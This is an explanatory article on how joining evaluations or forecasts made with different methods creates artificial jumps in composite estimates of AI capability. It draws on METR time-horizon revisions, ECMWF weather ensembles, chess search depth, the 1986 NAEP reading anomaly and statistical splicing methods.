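# Joining evaluations of different depth: artificial jumps, forecast revisions and how to report composite estimates of AI capability and risk

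## What is being joined: depth, lead time and the parts of a composite estimate

Evaluators and forecasters build composite estimates of AI capability and risk from more than one measurement. An evaluator may test one year's models on one set of tasks and the next year's on a harder set, or run a quick automated test on every model and a long expert study on a few. If the evaluator then combines the results into one number or one line on a chart, the estimate can change because the method changed, even if the AI's capability and risk did not.

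METR, a non-profit research institute, rates AI models by the length of task they can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. In 2025 it put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 138 minutes. In January 2026 it published Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which used more tasks and different software for running them, and its estimate for the same model rose to 214 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

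METR had found that the leading models' figures doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a rise of 55% amounts to about four months of progress, and many people would take it for progress of that size. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. On 25 February 2026, Coast FM wrote in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* that METR's latest results had turned the mood in the technology world "from feverish to panicked". Six days later, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the figures for recent models fell by up to 20%.

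### Time horizons, indices and forecasts

A time horizon is METR's measure. The paper that introduced it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To get one, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It has the model attempt every task several times. Then it fits an S-shaped curve to that model's results:

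$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the 50% time horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, which is shorter. When *β* is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The result measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended. METR warns against the second reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures. A model also does not succeed half the time on every task near its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

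A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. Unlike the minutes on METR's chart, index points have no meaning outside the index, because whoever builds it chooses the zero and the size of a point. A gap of ten points can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with other gaps on the same scale.

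A forecast needs a probability distribution as well as a headline figure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls the forecast she made in January 2026 for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to a figure between about 15 hours (her 20th percentile) and about 40 (her 80th). Cotra fixed the date and spread her probability over time horizons, whereas forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, such as those of the AI Futures Project, spread probability over dates. The headline date is usually the median, so half of the probability lies later, perhaps including some on the milestone never being reached.

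Measurements have a spread too. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes computing its intervals by repeatedly redrawing at random from the families of tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and refitting the curve each time. The spread of the results reflects chance in which tasks were included in the suite, but not errors in the human times, because the procedure treats those as exact.

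*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis with mostly AI-written code, found that including the omitted uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is what one would expect if an error stretches all task lengths by the same proportion, which raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would also change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

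A point estimate is the single best value, whereas a lower bound means only "at least this much". For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's point estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the next Anthropic model on its list, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A reading above 16 hours therefore supports little more than a lower bound of 16 hours. Plotting it as an ordinary point may make the same model's reading on a longer suite look like a leap.

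Ranges matter just as much when a company has tied its conduct to a number. Anthropic plans to have stronger protections in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up the development of better AI.) METR's range was 1.3 to 3, which extends from well below Anthropic's threshold to well above it, and METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Someone who hears only "twice" will think that Anthropic has reached the threshold.

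### Terms for joined estimates

Most of the examples below come from METR's change of task suite in January 2026.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | How much effort, detail and realism an evaluation or model puts into each thing it covers | Timing several professionals on a task is deeper than having a researcher guess the time |
| Lead time | How far ahead of the present a forecast looks | Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 had a lead time of just under a year |
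| Splice | To join results from two methods into one series or one number | METR drew a trend with old-suite figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new-suite figures for later models |
| Seam | The point at which one method's results give way to another's | In that trend, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
| Overlap | The models, tasks or dates that both methods measured | The 14 models, out of 33 on the old suite, that METR re-estimated |
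| Artificial jump | A change at a seam that comes from the change of method | GPT-5's move from 138 to 214 minutes, apart from noise between runs |
| Composite estimate | One figure built from several evaluations, models or judgements | METR's speed-up figure for Anthropic, which draws on test scores, training data and interviews |
| Vintage | The version of an estimate that its author published on a given date | GPT-5 has 138 minutes in the 2025 vintage and 214 in that of January 2026 |
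| Revision | The difference between two vintages of an estimate of the same quantity | The 76 minutes between those figures |
| News | The part of a revision due to new information about the world | Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks of Cotra's forecast, and she judged the forecast too low |
| Restated series | A series whose earlier values the author has recomputed with the current method | METR's figures after the correction of March 2026, which changed older models' values as well as recent ones |

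### Where a seam can lie

Depth and lead time are separate, but they are easy to confuse because deep studies tend to concern the present and long forecasts tend to be rough. METR's 11 weeks of work at Anthropic were deep and had a lead time of zero. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, extrapolates from METR's doubling time with a line of arithmetic and projects that models will be able to do month-long tasks in 2028. That forecast has a lead time of about two years and almost no depth.

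METR's and OpenAI's evaluations differ in depth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents succeed on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Yet a model with a 12-hour time horizon on METR's suite should, by definition, succeed on more than half of the tasks of either length. A line from METR's points to OpenAI's would show an apparent collapse in AI ability, mostly because the kind of work changes. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas a researcher's task comes with a history, colleagues and existing code. Subject matter differs too, and within OpenAI's figures success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so depth need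 not explain the whole gap.

METR's suite contains a smaller join of the same kind, because task lengths are measured less thoroughly in the range that the strongest models have reached. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. METR thinks 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

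In a forecast, the join is at the lead time where one prediction method replaces another. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised the estimate to 24 because growth might recently have sped up. Over a year, that adjustment is modest. A forecast for the 2030s depends much more on whatever replaces the trend, such as a model of how AI might speed up AI research, and the result can vary with the year in which the forecaster switches methods.

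Tests also differ in the range of difficulty they cover, and a step of the same nominal size may not mean the same thing across that range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Joining a test of short tasks to an equally careful test of long tasks can make the rate of progress seem to change where they meet, because the same proportional increase in task length adds a different amount of difficulty in each test.

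An update can open two of these seams at once. In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that were far longer than the old ones (a change of difficulty range) and tasks that were more open-ended (a change of depth). In one open-ended task, models designed evaluations and METR staff gave them grades such as "borderline above the bar". To plot such a grade on a chart of minutes, someone must first decide how many minutes the bar corresponds to.

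### Extending, averaging and converting

People use "combining" for three operations that go wrong in different ways.

Extending a series means continuing it with a new method, which can create an artificial jump where the methods meet. Scoring some models with both methods makes it possible to estimate the size of the jump, but only if someone has noticed that the method changed. OpenAI recently published a series on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi passes on an unresolved concern that the series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces that the model predicts. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so a score per piece gets worse even if the model understands the text equally well.

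Averaging combines several methods' answers to one question at one date. In its March post, METR tried 11 other ways of drawing the success curve for Opus 4.6, and the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% time horizon. METR kept its own curve and showed the others beside it, but an evaluator could have averaged them. Such an average creates no artificial jump as long as the methods stay the same. But if two methods give 8 and 12 hours for one model, and only the second is available for the next model and again gives 12, the published figure rises from 10 to 12, or by a fifth, even though the one method used on both models shows no change.

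Converting means translating one measure into another, such as index points into hours. It requires a relation between the two, normally fitted on models that have both measures, and that relation is a guess beyond the range of those models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons extrapolated from scores on the Epoch index with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds that the horizons greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can do. This is a fair criticism of reading a time horizon as a forecast of real work, but a weaker case against the measure, because a conversion from index points to METR's hours can be accurate without showing how AI performs on work of a different depth. METR says that an 8-hour time horizon does not mean 8 hours of an experienced employee's job, and Naam grants that METR understands the gap.

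### Why evaluators splice at all

Tests have to be replaced as models approach the maximum score, so evaluators can't avoid seams simply by using one test on every model. The best score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark from 2020, was 43.9% at first. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and leading models have since scored between 88% and 93%, which is about the ceiling because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers have moved on to harder benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. As Lee says, nobody can tell from such scores how much harder the new exam is than the old one.

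METR's suite saturates differently. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, few tasks remain that can show where its limit lies, so the interval widens sharply. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours. Within about a month of the expanded suite's release, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its February progress report.

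Re-testing every old model on the new suite would remove the need to join two sets of results, but companies withdraw old models. Some that remain, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would need substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and others were too far behind the best models at release to affect the trend. METR ran the new tasks on an early GPT-4 and on OpenAI's o1-preview before they became unavailable, but had to use its old software.

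Evaluations also take money and time. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to make it. Even the standard automated evaluation, about 1,000 runs, takes METR at least one to two weeks per model. After the May 2026 update, METR's page of current figures listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. An 11-week study inside a company is not feasible for every release, so between such studies any estimate of the same quantity has to come from a quicker method.

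## How a join produces a jump that is not there

A measured value is the sum of three parts:

$$m = x + b + e$$

Here *x* is the true value, *b* the method's bias (how far it reads too high or too low on average) and *e* the noise, which varies from one measurement to the next. If an evaluator measures one AI model with an old method and a later model with a new one, the change across the seam is:

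$$m_2 - m_1 = (x_2 - x_1) + (b_2 - b_1) + (e_2 - e_1)$$

When two models are scored with the same method, the biases in their scores are equal and cancel in the comparison, so even a badly biased test can track progress well. At a seam, where the method changes, the biases usually don't cancel. Suppose model A has a true score of 40 and its successor, model B, 44. A shallow test scores models 8 points too high, a deep test scores them 2 points too low, and neither test has any noise.

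| | Model A | Model B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Shallow test | 48 | 52 | +4 |
| Deep test | 38 | 42 | +4 |
| Joined series: shallow, then deep | 48 | 42 | −6 |

Either test alone would have shown the improvement of 4. The joined series shows a decline of 6 because the difference between the tests' biases lowers the later score by 10. An evaluator who switched from the deep test to the shallow one would have reported a rise of 14.

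Comparisons also tend to be noisier where two suites are joined. Models tested on the same suite face the same tasks, so if several of those tasks happen to suit AI unusually well, every model's score rises and the differences between them barely change. A new suite will favor or penalize AI by a different amount, so these errors don't cancel when the models being compared took different suites. The margin of error for comparing two models on one suite is therefore too narrow for comparing them across two.

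### Biases that change with capability

A bias that grows or shrinks as models improve changes the slope of a trend as well as its level. Suppose the shallow test reads 20% too high instead of 8 points too high. It then puts model A at 48 and model B at 52.8, and shows progress of 4.8 where the truth is 4. If the evaluator measures the next step, from 44 to 48, with the deep test, that test shows 4. Progress seems to slow down at the seam although it was steady throughout. Sliding the old scores down until they meet the new ones, which is the simplest correction, closes the gap and leaves the false slowdown in place. (On a logarithmic scale, as with METR's time horizons, a constant percentage error only shifts the line.)

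A ceiling is an extreme case. If a test cannot give more than 50, models with true scores of 48, 55 and 60 get 48, 50 and 50, and progress appears to stop. If the evaluator then adopts a test with no ceiling, and the next model has a true score of 62, the reported score rises by 12 points when the true score has risen by only 2. A test that is too hard has a floor instead. Models with true scores of 30, 40 and 49 may all get zero on it, and the first model to do better appears to be a sudden advance.

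Selection can create a jump even between two unbiased tests. Deep tests are expensive, so an evaluator may reserve them for models that did well on the quick one. Suppose ten models all have a true score of 40, but chance errors in the quick test put five at 45 and five at 35. If the evaluator gives the deep test only to the five that scored 45, they will average about 40 on it. The deep test then seems to score models about 5 points lower than the quick one, and adjusting for that difference would introduce a bias. If the quick test covers every model and the deep test covers only the strong ones, the average across models rises at the join because the weak models have dropped out.

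### Seams in lead time

If a forecaster changes models at a fixed lead time *k*, every future date eventually crosses the seam. The forecast made on day *t* for a date *T* is:

$$F_t(T) = \begin{cases} L(T) & \text{if } T - t > k \\ S(T) & \text{if } T - t \le k \end{cases}$$

where *L* is the long-range model's answer and *S* the short-range model's. Say that *k* is 12 months and that, for December 2028, the long-range model gives 20 and the short-range model gives 17. The published forecast is 20 until November 2027. In December 2027 the short-range model takes over and the forecast falls by 3. Neither model has changed its answer and nobody has learned anything about 2028, but anyone who follows the forecast for that one date sees a cut of 15%.

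If the two models differ by the same amount for other dates, the forecast for January 2029 falls by 3 a month later, the one for February 2029 a month after that, and so on. Each edition also has a step at 12 months ahead. Such regular revisions are a strong sign of an artificial jump, because a good forecast would already include any change that anyone could predict from the calendar alone.

Sometimes the fall does contain information. The short-range model may include factors that the long-range model omits, such as a delay in chip deliveries that a supplier announced in March 2027. The December cut then reflects a real event from nine months earlier, and anyone who looks for its cause in December's news will misidentify it.

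### Weather forecasts made from several models

Weather forecasts have had these joins since the early 1990s, when the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction began to use a finer model for the first part of a forecast and a coarser one for the rest. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) adopted the approach in 2006 for its ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts that start from slightly different estimates of the current weather. The spread between them indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

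Fine detail takes a lot of computing, which stops being worthwhile once the small features have become unpredictable. ECMWF therefore ran a model called T399 for days 0 to 10 and a coarser one, T255, for days 10 to 15. (A higher number means the model can represent finer waves, and so more detail.) In January 2010 it moved to T639 and T319 and kept the change at day 10. Buizza, Bidlot and colleagues (2007), in *The New ECMWF VAREPS (Variable Resolution Ensemble Prediction System)*, report that the extension from 10 to 15 days gave users some skilful longer-range forecasts. In 89 test cases, Buizza, Bidlot and colleagues (2006), in *The new ECMWF Variable Resolution Ensemble Prediction System (VAREPS)*, found the variable-resolution ensemble slightly better on average than a single-resolution ensemble that used the same amount of computing, especially in the early days.

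But the switch does produce a jump. *Impact of truncation on variable resolution forecasts* (Buizza, 2010) moved the switch to day 3, where its effect on rain is easier to see, and compared the result with an all-fine and an all-coarse ensemble. At the switch, the spread in 12-hour rainfall fell by about 18%, from 0.36 mm to an estimated 0.30 mm (worked back from a reading 12 hours later). The weather cannot have caused the drop, because the spread kept growing in the all-fine ensemble.

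Most of this fall is the difference-in-bias term in the identity above. At day 3 the all-coarse ensemble had about 20% less spread than the all-fine one, so some drop was inevitable. But over the tropics, the joined ensemble's spread fell for a while below even that of the all-coarse one. Buizza traced this extra drop to the switch between models. To start the coarse model, ECMWF converts the fine model's output to a coarser grid by averaging neighbouring points, which smooths out small differences between the 51 forecasts. In an idealised experiment with random rainfall at every point, averaging alone cut the spread by 40% to 60%. Real rain is less affected because neighbouring places tend to have similar weather. A join can therefore add an error that neither method has alone.

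ECMWF's remedy is to overlap the two models. It starts the coarse model at day 9 but uses its forecasts in the main series only from day 10, after the model has had 24 hours to regenerate small-scale rain. In the day-3 experiment, an overlap combined with some extra smoothing brought the spread close to the all-coarse level by the first reading after the switch. The overlap removes the excess dip but leaves the step from the fine model's level to the coarse model's. The effect also depends on the quantity measured, since the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which describes the large-scale flow of the atmosphere, showed no trace of the switch in any of the runs.

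Rainfall totals need separate treatment because the models count rain from the start of the forecast. At day 10 ECMWF overwrites the coarse model's running total with the fine model's, converted to the coarse grid. In *Computation of accumulated fields in VAREPS*, Buizza, Bidlot and colleagues (2006) explain that users can get the rain between, say, day 9 and day 11 by adding the rise from day 9 to day 10 on the fine grid to the rise from day 10 to day 11 on the coarse grid. Subtracting the day-9 total directly from the day-11 total will, on most grids, count the effect of the conversion as rain. They also warn users who plot a single place across the switch that the two models have different coastlines and mountains. In November 2012 ECMWF added overlap data to its regular distribution to deal with the wrong totals.

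The same change happens in reverse when we follow the forecast for a fixed date as it approaches. The forecast for a Saturday two weeks away comes from the coarse model at first, then from the fine model once that Saturday is within ten days. The spread in its rain forecast may widen at the switch, although the outlook has not become any less certain.

AI weather models have seams for a different reason. They forecast in steps and feed each output back in as the next input, so errors build up with every step. *Pangu-Weather* (2022) describes four separate models, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, which the system combines to keep the number of steps low. A seven-day forecast takes seven 24-hour steps instead of 168 one-hour steps, which makes it much more accurate. A 23-hour forecast takes three steps of 6 hours, one of 3 and two of 1. The forecast for hour 24 comes from a single step of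 the 24-hour model, which played no part in the forecast for hour 23, so an hourly chart has a seam between those two hours.

*On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) warns that this mixing of models can cause physically impossible discontinuities. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) compared the four models one at a time and found that the length of the step affected both how fast small initial differences grew and how far ahead the forecasts stayed skilful. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025), a study of heat waves in the United States, avoids the join by using only the 6-hour model, which also matches the output of the other systems in the comparison.

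The gain from chaining can still be large. *FuXi* (2023) describes a 15-day system that switches from one model to another as the lead time grows. Used alone, its base model did about as well for the first seven days and then deteriorated sharply. For temperature near the ground, the full chain stayed skilful for 14.5 days, against 10 for ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. Those scores are averages over many forecasts and do not test whether one hour of a forecast fits with the next. A chained forecast can therefore be the most accurate available and still contain jumps that do not reflect the weather.

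### The odd-even effect in game programs

In the weather cases the evaluator switches from one model to another. A chess program can produce a jump with a single method, if the depth to which it searches changes. The program looks a set number of turns ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. In lauriet's forum post *Asymmetrical evaluation*, a program gives the following scores for one position, in hundredths of a pawn:

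| Turns searched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −16 | −57 | −18 | −59 |

The position on the board is the same in all four columns. Another programmer on the forum gives the usual explanation, which is that a search of an odd number of turns ends with the program's own move, before the opponent can reply, and so scores the program's position too high. One more turn lets the opponent reply, and the score drops. Between searches of an even number of turns, the score moves by 2 hundredths of a pawn, but someone who saw only the last two scores might think that closer analysis had found a weakness worth two-fifths of a pawn.

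The third search takes the score almost all the way back to the first, so it would be a mistake here to treat the deeper of two results as a correction of the shallower one. Shawul's *odd-even effect* finds that the swing is much stronger in Reversi and Go than in chess, because every turn in those games flips pieces or adds one.

The choice of move can alternate too. Levene and Fenner (2023), in *The phenomenon of decision oscillation*, study a simplified game in which the program scores the final positions at random. They show that the program can favour a different one of two moves depending on whether it searches an odd or even number of turns. They also describe an experiment by other researchers on the chess endgame of king and rook against king, with errors added to the scoring formula. Searching deeper did not make the scores more accurate, but it improved the choice of move because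 the bias affected all positions about equally. Similarly, an AI test may rank models correctly even though its scores cannot be compared with those from another test.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The best-documented artificial jump in educational testing came from changes that the test's designers had not expected to matter. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the 1986 results seemed to show a substantial decline in reading since 1984 at ages 9 and 17 and a slight improvement at 13. According to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), this was apparently the first such result in NAEP's 18 years, and officials held back publication while they investigated.

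Several changes to the test could have caused the declines. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the age groups, testing only in spring instead of at three points in the school year, and the inclusion of four subjects, among them reading, science and mathematics. Pupils in 1986 still answered reading questions from 1984, but in a different context. *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Education Week, 1988) reports that an expert panel blamed the changes in the test's design and administration, but that one member, the reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought the declines were real.

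The scores from 1984 and 1986 could not settle this, because the year and the test had changed together. So in 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils. With pupils from the same year, the true change in the identity is zero:

$$m_{\text{new},\,1988} - m_{\text{old},\,1988} = (b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}) + \text{noise}$$

Any gap between the two versions beyond noise is then the difference in bias. Subtracting it from the fall between 1984 and 1986 leaves an estimate of the real change. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) did this analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Rothman (1990) reports in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that they concluded the declines probably came from asking the old questions in a new context.

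Repeating some old questions in a new test therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. Florida had a similar problem with its 2006 third-grade reading test, in which the questions meant to link it to earlier years appeared in different positions than before. The Buros Institute, which reviewed the test for the state, found no suitable formula to adjust for the move and strongly recommended against rescoring.

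### Tests for an artificial jump

The most direct test is to run both methods on the same subjects at the same time, as NAEP did. For AI models, this means giving a new model both the old suite and the new one. If scores continue smoothly on the old suite but jump on the new one, the jump probably comes from the change of suite. This inference fails when the old suite is near its ceiling, because its scores would continue smoothly even if capability had jumped.

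A jump may be only noise, so it makes sense to check its size before looking for a cause. If each reading has a standard error of *s* and the two errors are independent, the difference between the readings has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. A jump smaller than about 2.8*s* is within the range that chance alone would produce 95% of the time.

Timing can also help identify an artificial jump, which appears when the method changes, even if the subject being measured does not. GPT-5 was the same model before and after METR changed its suite in January 2026, so none of the rise in its time horizon can be progress. Timing is weaker evidence when the subject is also new. Evaluators often introduce harder tests because models have improved, so a real leap and a new test may well arrive together.

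An evaluator who controls the method can also move the join to test whether it causes the jump. ECMWF's operational switch was at day 10, and when Buizza put it at day 3, the drop in the spread of rain came at day 3. A drop caused by the weather would have stayed where it was. Similarly, a forecaster can change models at 18 months ahead instead of 12 and see whether the jump moves too, which requires no new measurements.

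A theory about the cause of a jump should predict which results jump and which do not. Buizza suspected the averaging of neighbouring points, which mainly affects small-scale features. When he filtered those features out of the rain forecasts, the drop in spread nearly disappeared. An evaluator who suspects that a suite's new tasks caused a jump can recompute the scores using only the tasks that both suites contain. If the jump remains, something other than the new tasks caused it, possibly the software or the scoring.

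Finally, a real change should show up in other evidence, and it usually lasts. Education Week (1990) reported that the reading of 17-year-olds improved between 1984 and 1988. A real collapse in 1986 would have had to reverse completely by 1988, which is hard to believe of a whole country's schools. For AI, the other evidence might be results on other benchmarks or the work people actually hand over to the model. A lack of change there is weaker evidence against a real jump, because a model can improve at long tasks without doing better on a benchmark of short ones.

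### When the jump is partly real

NAEP's rerun indicated that most of the apparent decline in reading in 1986 was false, but that a small part was real. Rothman reports that Zwick and colleagues found a slight decline at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and a return to the 1984 level by 1988.

Separating the real part of a change from the false part is difficult because the real part is estimated by subtracting one uncertain number from another. In an invented example, scores fall by 10 points between 1984 and 1986, and in 1988 the new version of the test gives results 8 points lower than the old one, which leaves an estimated real fall of 2 points. If each of the four averages has an independent standard error of 1.5, the estimate of the real fall has a standard error of 3, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 8 to a rise of about 4. This interval includes zero, so there may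 have been no real fall, although the false part is clear.

The subtraction also assumes that the two versions differed by the same amount in 1986 and 1988. If the new context depressed scores a little more in 1986 than in 1988, the calculation would produce a dip in 1986 followed by a recovery, even if children's reading had not changed. The dip was small, appeared at all three ages and was gone two years later, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a real decline. The comparison between 1984 and 1988 does not depend on the assumption, because pupils took the old version in both years. Zwick and colleagues described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP left 1986 out of its published trend.

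## Statistical methods for linking and combining

NAEP could leave 1986 out of its trend because it had results from the old version of the test for 1984 and 1988. An evaluator who wants to keep the results from before and after a change of method has to estimate how much the two methods' biases differ and adjust for it. Statistical techniques for doing this differ mainly in what has to stay constant for them to work.

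### Splicing by overlap

If some AI models have scores from both methods, the simplest adjustment moves every old score by the average gap between the two. This is the offset splice:

$$\tilde{y}_i = y_i^{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(y_j^{\text{new}} - y_j^{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of models in the overlap. The ratio splice multiplies instead of adding:

$$\tilde{y}_i = y_i^{\text{old}} \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{y_j^{\text{new}}}{y_j^{\text{old}}}$$

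The offset splice is right if the gap between the two evaluations is the same number of points for every model, and the ratio splice is right if the gap is the same percentage. For a quantity that grows by percentages, such as a time horizon, averaging the logarithms of the ratios makes sense. This turns the ratio splice into an offset splice on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose three models have taken both an old suite and a new one:

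| | Old suite | New suite | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 44 | +4 | 1.10 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | +5 | 1.10 |
| Model C | 60 | 78 | +18 | 1.30 |
| Mean | | | +9 | 1.17 |

An earlier model that scored 20 on the old suite and was never tested on the new one gets a converted score of 29 with the offset splice and about 23 with the ratio splice. Without model C, those scores would be 24.5 and 22. Including this one unusual model therefore raises the whole older series by 4.5 points with the offset splice, or by 6% with the ratio splice. The error isn't visible within the older part of the chart, because all its points move together. It appears where the two series join, and with the offset splice it makes progress there look 4.5 points smaller than it would without model C.

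Leaving out one model at a time shows that the mean difference depends mostly on C. It is 11.5 without A, 11 without B and 4.5 without C. The median difference, 5, is less sensitive to C. But three models are too few to tell whether C is an exception (perhaps its developer trained it on similar tasks) or the first sign that the gap grows with capability. If the gap does grow, the median will understate it for more capable models. The standard error of the mean difference is 4.5 points, and with only three models the 95% interval for the offset runs from about −10 to +28.

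Statistical offices try to use a long overlap between old and new series so that the link does not depend on an unusual period. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* recommends pricing the old and new baskets of a consumer price index side by side for a full year, because in any single month some seasonal products will be missing or unusually expensive. Statistics Sweden's *Linking a system of time series* (2012) reports that the office could link the old and new versions of its labour force survey because it collected data for both during 1986, before changing over in 1987. For AI, the equivalent of a full year would be a set of models from several companies that covers a wide range of capability.

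Errors accumulate when an evaluator repeatedly replaces the suite and links each new one to the previous one. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, four links give the oldest scores a standard error of 4 points, because the combined standard error grows with the square root of the number of links. Errors in the same direction grow faster. Four ratio splices that are each 5% too high raise the oldest scores by 22%. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988), an introduction to linking school and college tests, says that random error is fairly easy to quantify and systematic error much harder. Linking a new suite directly to the original avoids the intermediate links, if the evaluator can still run enough models on the original. Rounding can also matter over a long chain, and the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Linking of old and new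 indices* tells compilers to round only after the last link.

National accounts show how far repeated splicing can distort estimates of the past. Statisticians estimate a country's GDP from full data for one benchmark year, extend it with partial data, and make a new full estimate some years later. VoxEU's *Mismeasuring long run growth* gives the example of Nigeria, whose estimated GDP for 2013 rose by 89% when the benchmark year moved from 1990 to 2010. Statisticians then usually apply a ratio splice, which raises the estimates for all earlier years by the same percentage. New benchmarks tend to be higher because they cover more kinds of activity, so each splice makes the past look richer. For Spain, this puts income per head in the mid-19th century level with or above that of France.

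Interpolation, the alternative, keeps the old benchmark's level for the year it describes and spreads the gap between the old and new series over the years since. If an old series rises from 100 to 150 in ten years and the new method gives 180 for the last year, the ratio splice raises the starting value to 120 and keeps growth at 50%. Interpolation leaves the start at 100 and raises growth to 80%. It puts Spanish income at about 80% of French income, which VoxEU calls far more plausible.

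The choice between a ratio splice and interpolation depends on when the error in the old series arose. The ratio splice treats the old series as wrong by the same percentage throughout, whereas interpolation treats it as right at first and increasingly wrong later. *A mixed splicing procedure for economic time series* (de la Fuente) lets the user divide the correction between the two according to what is known about the cause of the error. An AI test close to its ceiling resembles the case for interpolation. It reads too low only for recent models, so scaling up the early scores would be a mistake.

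### Linking by shared tasks

Two suites can also share tasks instead of models. Item response theory, a standard framework in educational testing, places the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task on one scale:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the task's difficulty and *a* is the slope, which determines how sharply the chance of success changes with the difference between ability and difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time.

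METR's success curve uses the same formula as item response theory, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task length as the difficulty. Item response theory, however, estimates difficulty from which test-takers succeed rather than from task length.

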